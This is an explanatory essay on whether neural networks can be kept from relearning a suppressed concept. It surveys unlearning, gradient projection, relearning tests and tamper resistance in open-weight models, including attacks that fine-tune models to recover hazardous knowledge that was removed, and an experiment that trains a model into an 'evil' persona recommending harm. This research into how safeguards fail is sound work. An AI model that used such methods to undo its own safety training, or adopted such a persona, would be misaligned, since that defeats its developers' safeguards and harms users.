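# Whether a neural network can be kept from relearning a suppressed concept, and what science that would take

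## What it means to suppress a concept and to relearn it

A neural network usually learns more from its examples than the developer intended. A network trained on a text with sound arithmetic also learns the text's tone, verbal habits and any errors. Developers have therefore looked for ways to suppress a single concept, such as a trait or a body of knowledge, while the network keeps learning everything else. The concept often comes back under further training. Whether it has to come back, and how much training that takes, depends on how networks learn.

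### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Text enters as a list of numbers, each layer combines the numbers it receives using its weights, and the last layer produces a prediction. The intermediate results are called activations. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still change with each input.

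A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the network gave the true token a low probability. (The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text.) The gradient then lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

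new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of text, for thousands or millions of steps. The rule changes whichever weights lower the loss, and nothing in it refers to arithmetic, tone or truth.

Most current systems go through this process at least twice. Pretraining uses a large and varied body of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or way of answering. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, point out that researchers still know little about how fine-tuning alters what the network learned in pretraining. Both stages use the same update rule, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already give the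 network many abilities.

### How a network carries a concept

A concept is a property of inputs or behaviour that a network can track or express, such as a passage being in French, a number being even, or a speaker talking like a pirate. Its representation is the pattern of activations or weights the network uses to encode it.

Researchers often look for that pattern as a direction. In the small networks of Luo and colleagues, the activations for one token at one layer are 512 numbers, which one can read as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed way of moving that point. If the network represents pirate speech as a direction, then pushing the activations along it should make the output sound more like a pirate and change little else. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks), demonstrated this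 in December 2024. It asked Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, about the Andromeda Galaxy, and strengthened a single internal feature to make the model answer like a pirate.

Researchers can find such directions with probes or sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in the activations, without changing the network. The researcher must choose the concept in advance and supply labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A person or another language model then labels each direction by examining the texts that activate it. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, describes sparse autoencoders as "interpreter models" in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (2024), and the directions they find are usually called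 features. The labels are guesses about what each direction does, and a concept may not correspond to exactly one direction.

### Arithmetic in pirate speech

McGrath's February 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, illustrates the difficulty with a small example. A developer who wants only to improve a model's maths trains it on text in which it does basic maths while speaking like a pirate. After enough training, the model is better at maths, but it also always speaks like a pirate.

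The loss combines these two lessons. In the training sentence "Seven and five be twelve, matey", the network has to add to predict "twelve", and it has to model pirate speech to predict "be" where ordinary English has "is". Predicting either word correctly lowers the loss, so both predictions affect the weight update, which sums the contributions from every word.

McGrath shows how one might take the sum apart again. He looks at the residual stream, the running set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, and computes how the loss would respond to a change in it at each token. For each sparse-autoencoder feature he then calculates

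score of a feature = average over tokens of (feature's activation × inner product of feature's direction and gradient)

The inner product has a large magnitude when the gradient lies along the feature's direction, so a large score marks a feature that training on this text would push on. In McGrath's example, the list includes pirate and mathematical features, but also features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", which nobody was trying to teach. He calls the method somewhat hacky, and the essay has no figures on how well it predicts what the model ends up learning, but the example does illustrate how many things one text can teach.

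McGrath also grants that the example is a toy. The developer could generate the same sums in plain English, or collect pairs of plain and piratical solutions and train the model to prefer the plain ones. Those remedies work because the pirate style is obvious. In a large corpus, no one has listed most of the unwanted lessons, and learning there is what McGrath calls "all-or-nothing," meaning that the developer can either accept the whole update from a text or leave the text out.

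### Activations, weights and the training signal

Suppose the developer keeps the pirate text and tries to suppress the pirate. There are three places to do it.

A developer can suppress a concept in the activations while the network runs, either by subtracting the pirate direction at some layer or by holding the pirate feature at zero. The weights don't change, so anyone who turns the suppression off restores the pirate concept without any training.

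Suppression in the weights changes the network itself. Most methods that go by the name of unlearning belong here. They use a forget set, which shows what the network should lose, and a retain set, which shows what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a simple version, Gradient Difference, which trains the network to minimise

(loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

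so that it gets worse at pirate talk and stays good at everything else. Another of the methods they examine, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, trains the weights until forget-set text produces activations that point in a random direction. In both cases the developer ends up with a network that no longer talks like a pirate and has no extra machinery attached. That alone does not show that the pirate has gone from the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies a test: fine-tune the edited network on paragraphs about the concept that leave out the answers to the exam questions, and see whether the answers return anyway. If they do, the method had suppressed the concept and not removed it.

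The training signal is the remaining place, and suppression there affects what the network will learn next. The best-known technique is gradient projection, which McGrath's essay calls gradient surgery. Let *g* be the gradient and *d* the pirate direction, scaled to length one. The developer replaces *g* with

*g* − (*g* · *d*) *d*

which has no component along *d*, and lets training carry on. The loss has not changed. The text is still in pirate speech, and a network that speaks like a pirate still predicts it better. One can also act on the training signal by changing the data or the prompts, so that the loss stops rewarding the pirate at all. McGrath regards the difference between blocking a lesson and removing the reason for it as fundamental, and a good deal of the disagreement about suppression turns on whether he is right.

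### Continuing reward and later training

The question "Can a network be kept from relearning a concept?" has two possible meanings, and a method that succeeds under one might fail under the other.

The question could be about continuing reward. The same training run goes on, and every batch includes pirate text that rewards the network for talking like a pirate. The suppression has to withstand this reward for as long as training continues.

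It could also be about later training, where the developer has finished suppressing the pirate and somebody then trains the network on something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines this formally, requiring that the later dataset share no examples with the content whose return the researchers are watching for. The difficulty of the test depends on the later dataset. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, as its harmless case. For its harmful case, it used 10 or 30 per cent of the forget set and checked whether the rest came back. It reports substantial recovery of the unlearned knowledge. The paragraphs in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* fall between these two cases because they are about the concept but do not give the answers. Lee and colleagues run the hardest of these tests, fine-tuning on the forget set for 500 steps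 at several learning rates and recording the worst result. For the pirate, the equivalent datasets, from easiest to hardest, would be a cookery book, a history of piracy in ordinary prose, a tenth of the original pirate sums, and all of those sums.

The pirate's return means something different in each case. If it reappears after training on the cookery book, the weights must still have held most of what was needed, because the recipes contained no pirate talk to learn from. If it reappears after training on a thousand pages of pirate sums, the network may have learned it again. The two cases also differ in who is involved. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the accidental loss of a safeguard from an attack by someone who has the weights and intends to undo it. A suppression that survives ordinary fine-tuning may be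 enough to guard against accidents but do little to stop an attacker.

### Why "for ever" is the wrong standard

If a developer removed every trace of pirate speech from a network, the network would be like one that had never been trained on it. It would still learn to talk like a pirate if trained on enough pirate text, as the original did. So long as the network has the capacity and can still learn, removal can at most make relearning take as much training as learning for the first time.

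Durability is therefore a matter of how much training it takes to relearn the concept, which Rosati and colleagues count in optimisation steps. They exclude anyone with the resources to train a model from scratch, since nothing done to the released weights would stop such a person. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines the measure exactly, as the first training step *t* at which the expected loss on a chosen dataset is at or below a chosen threshold ε. This number depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the data, so a result such as 200 steps means very little unless it is compared with the result for a network that never had the concept, trained in the same way.

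Lee and colleagues made that comparison. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and Korean was to be unlearned. Then they trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on only the billion English tokens. If the unlearned model learns Korean much faster than the oracle does, it had kept some Korean. If the two take equally long, the unlearning worked as well as never teaching Korean. In the pirate example, the oracle would be a model that learned the same sums from plain English.

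A control of this kind is necessary even when the later training data don't seem to teach the concept. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that a model that never saw the forget set can learn some of its content from fine-tuning on related material, and without a control this would look like relearning.

The ceiling is not a strict limit, though. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained controls after the same relearning attack. Every unlearned model learned less of the forgotten class than the control on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. Luo and colleagues found a similar split within one network, which they pretrained on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules and fine-tuned on text that used only half the rules, before restoring the full grammar. For a long stretch of the fine-tuning, the network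 relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. It relearned the bottom-level rules more slowly than from scratch at every point, because it first had to undo the suppression. That comparison rests on a single run, and a random network is a less closely matched control than Lee's oracle because it also has everything else to learn. Still, it shows that a network can be slow to relearn a concept for reasons other than the concept's absence. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also prove that a network can hold no information about a concept and still learn it very quickly.

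### The claim that gradient descent always wins

McGrath put the pessimistic view bluntly in a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. He explained that when a developer projects the pirate concept out of the gradient, the data still reward pirate speech, and components in many parts of the network support it, so blocking one leaves the others free. Projection tries to stop gradient descent without changing what the loss rewards, he said, and "gradient descent will always win."

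This claim covers only training in which the reward continues, so we can't infer from it whether a cookery book would bring the pirate back. McGrath also has a stake in the answer, since Goodfire is developing the alternatives, and he said in the same interview that the company holds some of its methods back for both commercial and safety reasons. His essay makes the slightly milder claim that projection "will eventually fail", but neither source gives the number of steps the pirate took to return. Projection is useless for most purposes if it delays the pirate by only a few hundred steps. But if the delay is longer than any training run a developer would pay for, the eventual failure wouldn't matter to that developer, even if McGrath is right about "always".

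## Whether suppression hides a concept or removes it

How long a suppression lasts depends partly on whether the weights still carry the concept.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a network trained on ordinary text will probably have learned this. Imagine a world in which the date was 1949, and suppose that somebody trains the same network there and applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which world the network came from. With *Y* for the true answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning method, the condition is

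I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. Above zero, some of the fact is still there, however silent the network is about it.

Whether hiding a concept is enough depends on the purpose. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of unlearning methods, that a data-protection law may require removal, while for filtering harmful knowledge it may be enough that the network behaves as if the knowledge were gone. They also note that many methods meant to remove knowledge seem to suppress it instead.

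Since nobody can compute the mutual information for a large network, researchers use substitutes. They can check whether prompts still elicit the concept, whether a trained probe can detect it, or how slowly it returns when the network is retrained. These tests can disagree. Deeb and Roger mention that probes recover little from models treated with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), although suitably worded prompts still elicit the knowledge. Slow relearning can also mislead, because a method can slow fine-tuning without removing anything. This is a reason for caution about *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which proposes the delay as the measure of successful unlearning.

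### Savings in relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, found that he relearned forgotten lists faster than he had first learned them, and called the difference savings. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied a more surprising version in a neural network. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 random pairings of ten-digit binary strings until it recalled them perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairings without rehearsing the originals, which damaged its memory of them. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original pairings and measured its recall of the other 50.

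Early in retraining, the 50 unpractised pairings improved almost as much as the practised ones. This held even when Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on only ten pairings. The pairings were random, so the network could not have inferred the rest from the practised ones. Their explanation is that each pairing depends on many weights, and practising some of the old pairings pushes those weights back towards their old values.

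The size of the effect can be calculated for a simpler network without hidden units. When the inputs are random zeros and ones, a small training step on one pairing improves any other, on average, by a quarter as much as direct practice would. If direct practice counts as 1 unit of improvement, practising 50 pairings improves an unpractised one by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each practised pairing improves by 1 unit from its own practice and 49 × 0.25 from the others, or 13.25 in all, so the unpractised pairings start out improving 94 per cent as fast. With ten practised pairings, the figure is 77 per cent. The effect requires overlapping inputs and fades as retraining continues.

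*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) set out Hinton and Plaut's experiment as a protocol. A network learns two sets of associations, partly forgets them, and is retrained on one set. The experimenter then measures the change in error on the other. Tests of unlearning in language models now follow nearly the same steps. Hinton and Plaut weren't trying to remove anything, but an unlearning method is supposed to leave nothing for the retraining to restore.

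### Linear erasure and the limits of its guarantee

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). The method trains a linear probe to read a concept from the activations, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what is left. It repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues replaced this loop with a formula in *LEACE* (2023). A linear probe can't improve on a constant guess if the activations have the same average with the concept as without it. LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance.

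The resulting guarantee covers every linear probe scored with a standard convex loss, as long as the activations have the same statistics as the data the developer used to fit the erasure. It does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose an activation is 0 for ordinary speech and either +1 or −1, equally often, for pirate speech. Its average is 0 in both cases, so the guarantee holds, but squaring it identifies pirate speech every time. A network's later layers are nonlinear and could learn to do something similar.

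The guarantee also covers only the activations at one layer, not the weights that produce them. The earlier layers may still compute the concept before the erasure deletes it. Further training changes the activations, so the old formula may no longer fit them.

### How a relearning test works

Retraining doesn't depend on a single probe, but it may teach the network the facts being tested. To avoid this in a relearning test, researchers apply unlearning to the whole forget set, fine-tune the network on one part of it, and test the network on the rest. If the facts are independent, fine-tuning on the first part can't teach the network the rest. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) likewise requires that the relearning data give no direct information about the test questions.

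Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a filtered set of questions on hazardous subjects, and random birthdays for invented people. The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, but they had to teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 questions for retraining and held out 157. They unlearned the facts from plain text, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and they considered only unlearning that cost the model at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on other material. Their measure was

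recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate above 88 per cent: RMU, Gradient Difference, and training on wrong answers. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the dates until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining recovered most of the supposedly forgotten information.

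For the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that guesses among four options scores 25 per cent, so even complete removal would leave a recovery rate of at least about a quarter, and these two methods came close to that. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallower and easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts before unlearning them will make unlearning look better than it is.

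The researchers also checked the test on a model in which they knew the knowledge was hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent. The test might still miss a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts wouldn't uncover the others. A high score after retraining is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge was hidden than a low score is that it was removed.

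### What newer tests have found

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models usually recover much of the unlearned knowledge quickly when trained on a small part of the forget set or on related text. Much of the newer work is about which text brings the knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025) tested relearning text ranging from passages loosely related to the unlearned subject to filler text. All of it undid the unlearning to some extent, and text that overlapped more with the unlearned data was more effective.

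Papers disagree about what counts as overlap. *BLUR* attributes the effect to shared topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes it to shared sentence structure, and reports a case in which text about the same people in a different format restored nothing. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* similarly reports that relearning tended to need fewer samples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data. We would expect both results if the network had kept the answers but learned not to answer questions of a certain form.

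A benchmark with only direct questions may overstate how much a model has forgotten. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts, such as a question about the birthplace of a novel's author that doesn't name the author. With five unlearning methods, most of the models revealed more of the suppressed knowledge on multi-hop questions than on direct ones.

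Methods are also hard to compare because their models start retraining at different accuracies. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore applies Deeb and Roger's test to models that had nearly the same accuracy on the forget set before retraining, and compares their held-out accuracy afterwards.

### Reading the weights of a small network

These tests show that knowledge comes back, but not where it was in the meantime. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for it in networks small enough to read. Their two-layer networks learn to recognise when a list of true-or-false inputs satisfies a logical formula such as

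(*x*₆ and *x*₁₅ and *x*₁₁ and *x*₁₀) or (*x*₉ and *x*₃ and *x*₀ and *x*₇) or …

Each bracket is a clause that stands for a concept. One can find the clauses in the first layer's weights. Some neurons detect a particular clause through large positive weights on its inputs, while others suppress false alarms.

Kodama and colleagues erased clauses in three ways, choosing settings that made the network miss the erased clause but still recognise the others. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples without the clause.

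They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs and recorded how many epochs each one took to detect the erased clause again in 80 per cent of cases. The table gives the median for formulas whose clauses share no inputs. The last column gives the cosine distance between the old and new clause weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation.

| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on the other clauses | Retrained on all clauses | Distance from original weights |
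|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) | 9 | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never | 0.989–1.013 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the clause's weights, moving them just far enough for the network to miss the clause. In many runs, the clause came back with no examples of it in the training data. It came back even more easily when clauses shared inputs. In that case, every task-vector network recovered the clause from training on the other clauses alone, in a median of six epochs.

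The distilled network can serve as a rough control, since it started from random weights and trained on no examples of the clause. It needed 17 epochs to learn the clause from direct examples, so the other two methods had left behind something that saved seven to ten epochs of training. The control is imperfect because the distilled network failed to learn the clause from the full dataset, which had been enough to teach the original network every clause. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding of the other clauses left no easy way to add another. If they're right, some of its resistance came from that encoding rather than from the clause's absence.

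They also investigated why training on unrelated clauses could restore the erased one. The edit might have been so shallow that almost any disturbance would undo it, or training might have moved the weights back along the path that erasure had taken. They measured what proportion of the movement during recovery lay along that path. After task-vector erasure and retraining on unrelated clauses, it was 0.96 to 1.00, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 expected from random movement in so few dimensions.

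Kodama and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning reverses the erasure, much as Hinton and Plaut supposed in 1987. The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Because the inputs of a clause are interchangeable, training will tend to raise or lower their weights together, so the weights would move along the same line whether or not the erasure was being reversed. The proportion also doesn't show whether the weights moved forwards or backwards, though the network's renewed ability to detect the clause suggests that they moved back.

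*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that, in language models, distance from the original weights doesn't predict how durable suppression is. A large change may fall mostly on weights that the retained knowledge needs, while a small change to the right weights may last.

### Neurons that mask the answer

No one can read the weights of a language model clause by clause. *Erase or Hide?* instead estimates what each neuron contributes to an answer:

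influence = neuron's activation × gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation

Unlearning that erased a fact should reduce the influence of neurons that push the model towards the correct answer. In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the common methods mostly increased the influence of neurons that push it away instead. *Erase or Hide?* concludes that these methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which mask the knowledge while the neurons that carry it remain largely intact.

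After Gradient Difference, the masking in Llama was mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The network still contained information about the answer. *Erase or Hide?* used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions, to see whether the model favoured the correct answer over a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that had lost the fact should be right half the time, but in layers 18 to 27 this one was right only about 20 per cent of the time. Reversing its choices would have given the correct answer about 80 per cent of the time, which couldn't happen if the information were gone.

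The retraining results need more careful interpretation. The forget set was 5 per cent of 664 questions about celebrities, or about 33 questions, each with three options. Before retraining, the models scored zero on it because the test excluded questions that a model had answered correctly by chance. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, Llama's accuracy on the rest was 68 per cent when the answers had been suppressed with gradient ascent, 53 with RMU, 48 with Gradient Difference and 18 with Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model away from its old answers.

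A model that had forgotten everything would still go from zero to about 33 per cent if it started guessing. The score of 18 per cent is therefore not evidence of recovery, and neither are Llama's scores after training on harmless instructions, none of which rose above 33 per cent. After the same training, the Qwen model suppressed with gradient ascent reached 64 per cent. With so few questions, a difference of a few points means little, but the largest recoveries are well above what guessing would produce.

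The best evidence that the masks matter comes from preventing them. *Erase or Hide?* added a penalty to Gradient Difference that discourages negative influence from growing, and Llama's accuracy after the same retraining was 15 per cent instead of 48. However, *Erase or Hide?* acknowledges that the diagnosis depends on one way of estimating influence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related effect in which words from the forget set can become triggers that spoil a model's answers to harmless questions, which is roughly what one would expect from a mask that responds to the wording.

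### Help from related knowledge

A network can relearn a concept quickly even if suppression removed it. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than most people, without ever having known it before. Similarly, a network that has unlearned a concept keeps much of its general knowledge, which may help it relearn or infer what it lost.

A model can sometimes deduce a missing fact from the facts it retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this with family relationships. For example, a model that has lost the fact that two people are siblings could deduce it from knowing who their parents are. Preventing such deductions can require unlearning more than ten facts to remove one.

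Fine-tuning a model to test whether it still has suppressed knowledge can also teach it something new. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and then asked it about other people in the benchmark. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it had nothing to recover, and knowing about one invented person shouldn't help with another. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. The same problem affects tests that search for a prompt to bring knowledge back. By a rough estimate in the same paper, a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, and the correct answers credited to one such prompt would take only about 1,430 bits to encode, so the prompt itself might have supplied the answers.

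The remedy is a control that never had the concept, like the English-only model that Lee and colleagues trained. One counts only the recovery beyond the control's:

excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the control

Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays in their study. After training on some of the birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out ones, so teaching can't explain the return to 83 per cent when the knowledge had been deliberately hidden. An equivalent control for knowledge from pretraining would mean pretraining Llama 3 again without those facts. The well-known 88 per cent figure therefore rests on the argument that training on some facts teaches a model little about the others. That's plausible for the dates of separate events, but harder to be sure of for exam questions.

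Image classifiers take less compute to retrain, and the control has given clear results for them. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, recount how Siddiqui and colleagues reversed unlearning by fine-tuning classifiers only on the data they were meant to keep. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), most of the unlearning methods failed in this way, while the control, a model retrained without the forgotten data, stayed robust. General knowledge can't explain that difference, because the control could have benefited from it equally.

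Dehghani and colleagues tried to recover a forgotten class of images without training on any real images. They generated random points in the space of the network's internal features and kept those that its final layer classified with the least confidence, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. They labelled these points as the forgotten class, retrained only the final layer on them, and then tested the network on real images. Because the rest of the network stayed fixed, the retraining could only use distinctions that its features already made.

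Those features might separate the class simply because they're good features, so Dehghani and colleagues subtracted the score of a matched network that had never seen the class. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than this control did. For the others, recovery was no evidence that unlearning had left any knowledge of the class in the network.

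## Why gradient descent finds a suppressed concept again

An edit can come undone when the weights still carry most of the concept, but McGrath's claim about the pirate also covers a concept that the developer blocks at every training step. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. The data reward the concept, so the loss falls when the network expresses it more strongly.
2. The network has several routes to the concept, meaning several sets of weights that could each produce it.
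3. The intervention blocks only some of these routes.
4. Training lasts long enough for another route to develop.

If all four premises are true, the concept comes back. As long as the loss can fall along an open route, the gradient along it isn't zero, so each step strengthens that route a little, and by the fourth premise, there are enough steps. This requires only an update rule that keeps changing whichever weights lower the loss, so the network doesn't have to want anything, although McGrath says in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that it "wants to learn to be a pirate".

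### What gradient projection leaves behind

Gradient projection, a simple example of such a block, replaces the full gradient *g* with *g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *d*) *d*, where *d* is the pirate direction, scaled to length one. A small step against *g*′ lowers the loss in proportion to the inner product of *g* and *g*′, which equals the squared length of *g*′. The loss therefore keeps falling unless the whole gradient lies along *d*. It falls a quarter more slowly than with the full gradient if the cosine of the angle between *g* and *d* is 0.5, and 1 per cent more slowly if the cosine is 0.1.

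What happens to the concept in the meantime depends on the remaining routes. Suppose there are two, with strengths *u* and *v* that both start at zero, and the network fully expresses the concept when they add up to 1. The loss is

½(1 − *u* − *v*)²

The error is 1 − *u* − *v*. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds a tenth of the error to *u* and a tenth to *v*, so the error shrinks by a fifth. After ten steps it is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. If the developer projects out the direction of *u*, only *v* grows, so the error shrinks by a tenth at each step and is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 after ten. The block slows relearning, but the error approaches zero in both runs.

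Blocking *u* also makes *v* grow to 1 instead of ½. When both routes are open, each grows to ½, because *u* removes half of the error. Blocking one route leaves more error for the others to reduce, so they become stronger than they would have without the block.

How long this takes depends on how fast the open route learns. If *v* learns 20 times more slowly than *u*, then blocking *u* leaves the concept at about 0.10 after 20 steps, compared with 0.89 without the block. A developer who tested the network at that point would think the method had worked, but after 1,000 steps the concept is at 0.99.

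This model assumes the first three premises, so it can't be evidence for them. It does show that McGrath's essay for Goodfire and his interview both lack a measurement of how fast the other routes are in a real network.

### A test on an "evil" persona

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that McGrath co-wrote, provides some measurements. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, on answers that recommend manipulating and hurting people. At each layer, they represented the "evil" persona in these answers as a direction, the model's average activations on evil answers minus its average on non-evil ones.

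They then changed the gradient's component along this direction, at the output of every layer and for every token, and left the rest of the gradient alone. They did this for one epoch (one pass through the training data). Another language model scored the resulting answers for evil from 0 to 100.

| Component of the gradient along the "evil" direction | Score after training on evil answers | Score after training on normal answers |
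|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |

Removing the component, which is called gradient projection, made no detectable difference. The gap of 0.4 is smaller than the standard error of either score. The experiment tested learning with a block in place rather than relearning, since nobody had suppressed an evil persona in the model beforehand. But McGrath's claim covers both cases, and it held within a single epoch.

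The projection had little effect partly because it removed little of the gradient. Before training, the average cosine between the evil direction and the direction in which gradient descent would push the activations was 0.0122 at layer 20. If every token had that cosine, projection would remove about 0.015 per cent of the gradient's squared length at that layer. The cosine varies from token to token, so the true share is larger, but probably still tiny.

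Projection also doesn't stop activations from moving along the blocked direction, because training changes only the weights, and a single weight usually affects many directions. Suppose raising one weight increases both pirate speech and nautical vocabulary. If the developer deletes the pirate part of the signal, the nautical part still raises the weight, and pirate speech increases too. The model may therefore relearn the trait through the blocked direction itself. The score of 89.6 doesn't show whether this happened or whether the model expressed the trait through other directions.

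Forcing the component to weaken the trait kept the score at 0.5. But this method pushes in the opposite direction rather than just blocking, so the result isn't a clear counterexample to "gradient descent will always win." Grant and colleagues report that beyond one epoch, the push drives the activations far along the evil direction and the model's answers become incoherent.

The two-route model gives some idea of why. If every step lowers *u* by as much as it raises *v*, their sum stays at zero and the concept never appears. But the error also stays at 1, so *u* keeps falling and *v* keeps rising without limit. No real network could sustain that while still doing its other work.

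The experiment covered one trait in one model and removed only one direction at each layer. Removing more directions might work better. Removing them from the activations as well as from the gradient might also work better, because later layers then couldn't use those directions during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that does this, called concept ablation fine-tuning.

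### Whether the data reward the concept

How strongly training pushes a network towards a concept depends on the network as well as the data. Once a network predicts pirate speech as well as it can, more pirate text hardly changes it. In the unprotected training run of Grant and colleagues, the average cosine along the evil direction fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. Suppressing pirate speech raises the network's error on pirate text, so gradient descent pushes it towards pirate speech again. A developer who suppresses a concept and then resumes training on the same data therefore recreates the conditions under which the network first learned it.

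Measuring the reward along one direction before training can give the wrong answer about whether the first premise applies. Grant and colleagues found that data full of flattery pushed very slightly against their sycophancy direction, with an average cosine of −0.0013, yet the model still scored 94.1 for sycophancy after training. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a related measure gave −0.14 for the tendency to make up facts, and training still raised the score for that trait to 99.2. The data clearly rewarded both traits, but not along the directions the researchers had chosen.

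Gradient descent can reward a concept that never appears in the training data. Earlier researchers told a language model to love owls, asked it for lists of numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on the lists. The student acquired the preference for owls. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried to stop this kind of transfer by forbidding the first model to write the characters that carried the trait. When they compared a raven-loving model with a snail-loving one, the difference in character frequencies between the two models' lists was still 81 per cent as large under their widest ban as without it. The ban cut the preference that students acquired to a quarter of its original strength, so training on what looked like plain numbers still rewarded the preference somewhat. When Kim and Choi instead made the average size of the numbers equal, the transfer didn't change.

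### Whether the network has another route

Evidence that networks have spare routes predates the current argument about projection. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how this changed the later layers' contributions to the score of the model's original answer.

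When they did this at the middle layers, the later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer contributing more than usual. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The model had trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and was a common explanation for such backups.

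McGrath and colleagues did no retraining. The network compensated within a single run, with all its weights fixed, so the Hydra effect is evidence for the second premise but not for relearning. Even that evidence is incomplete, because the paper shows recovery only in the score of one answer. It leaves open whether the network also rebuilds the internal features that the missing layer would have supplied.

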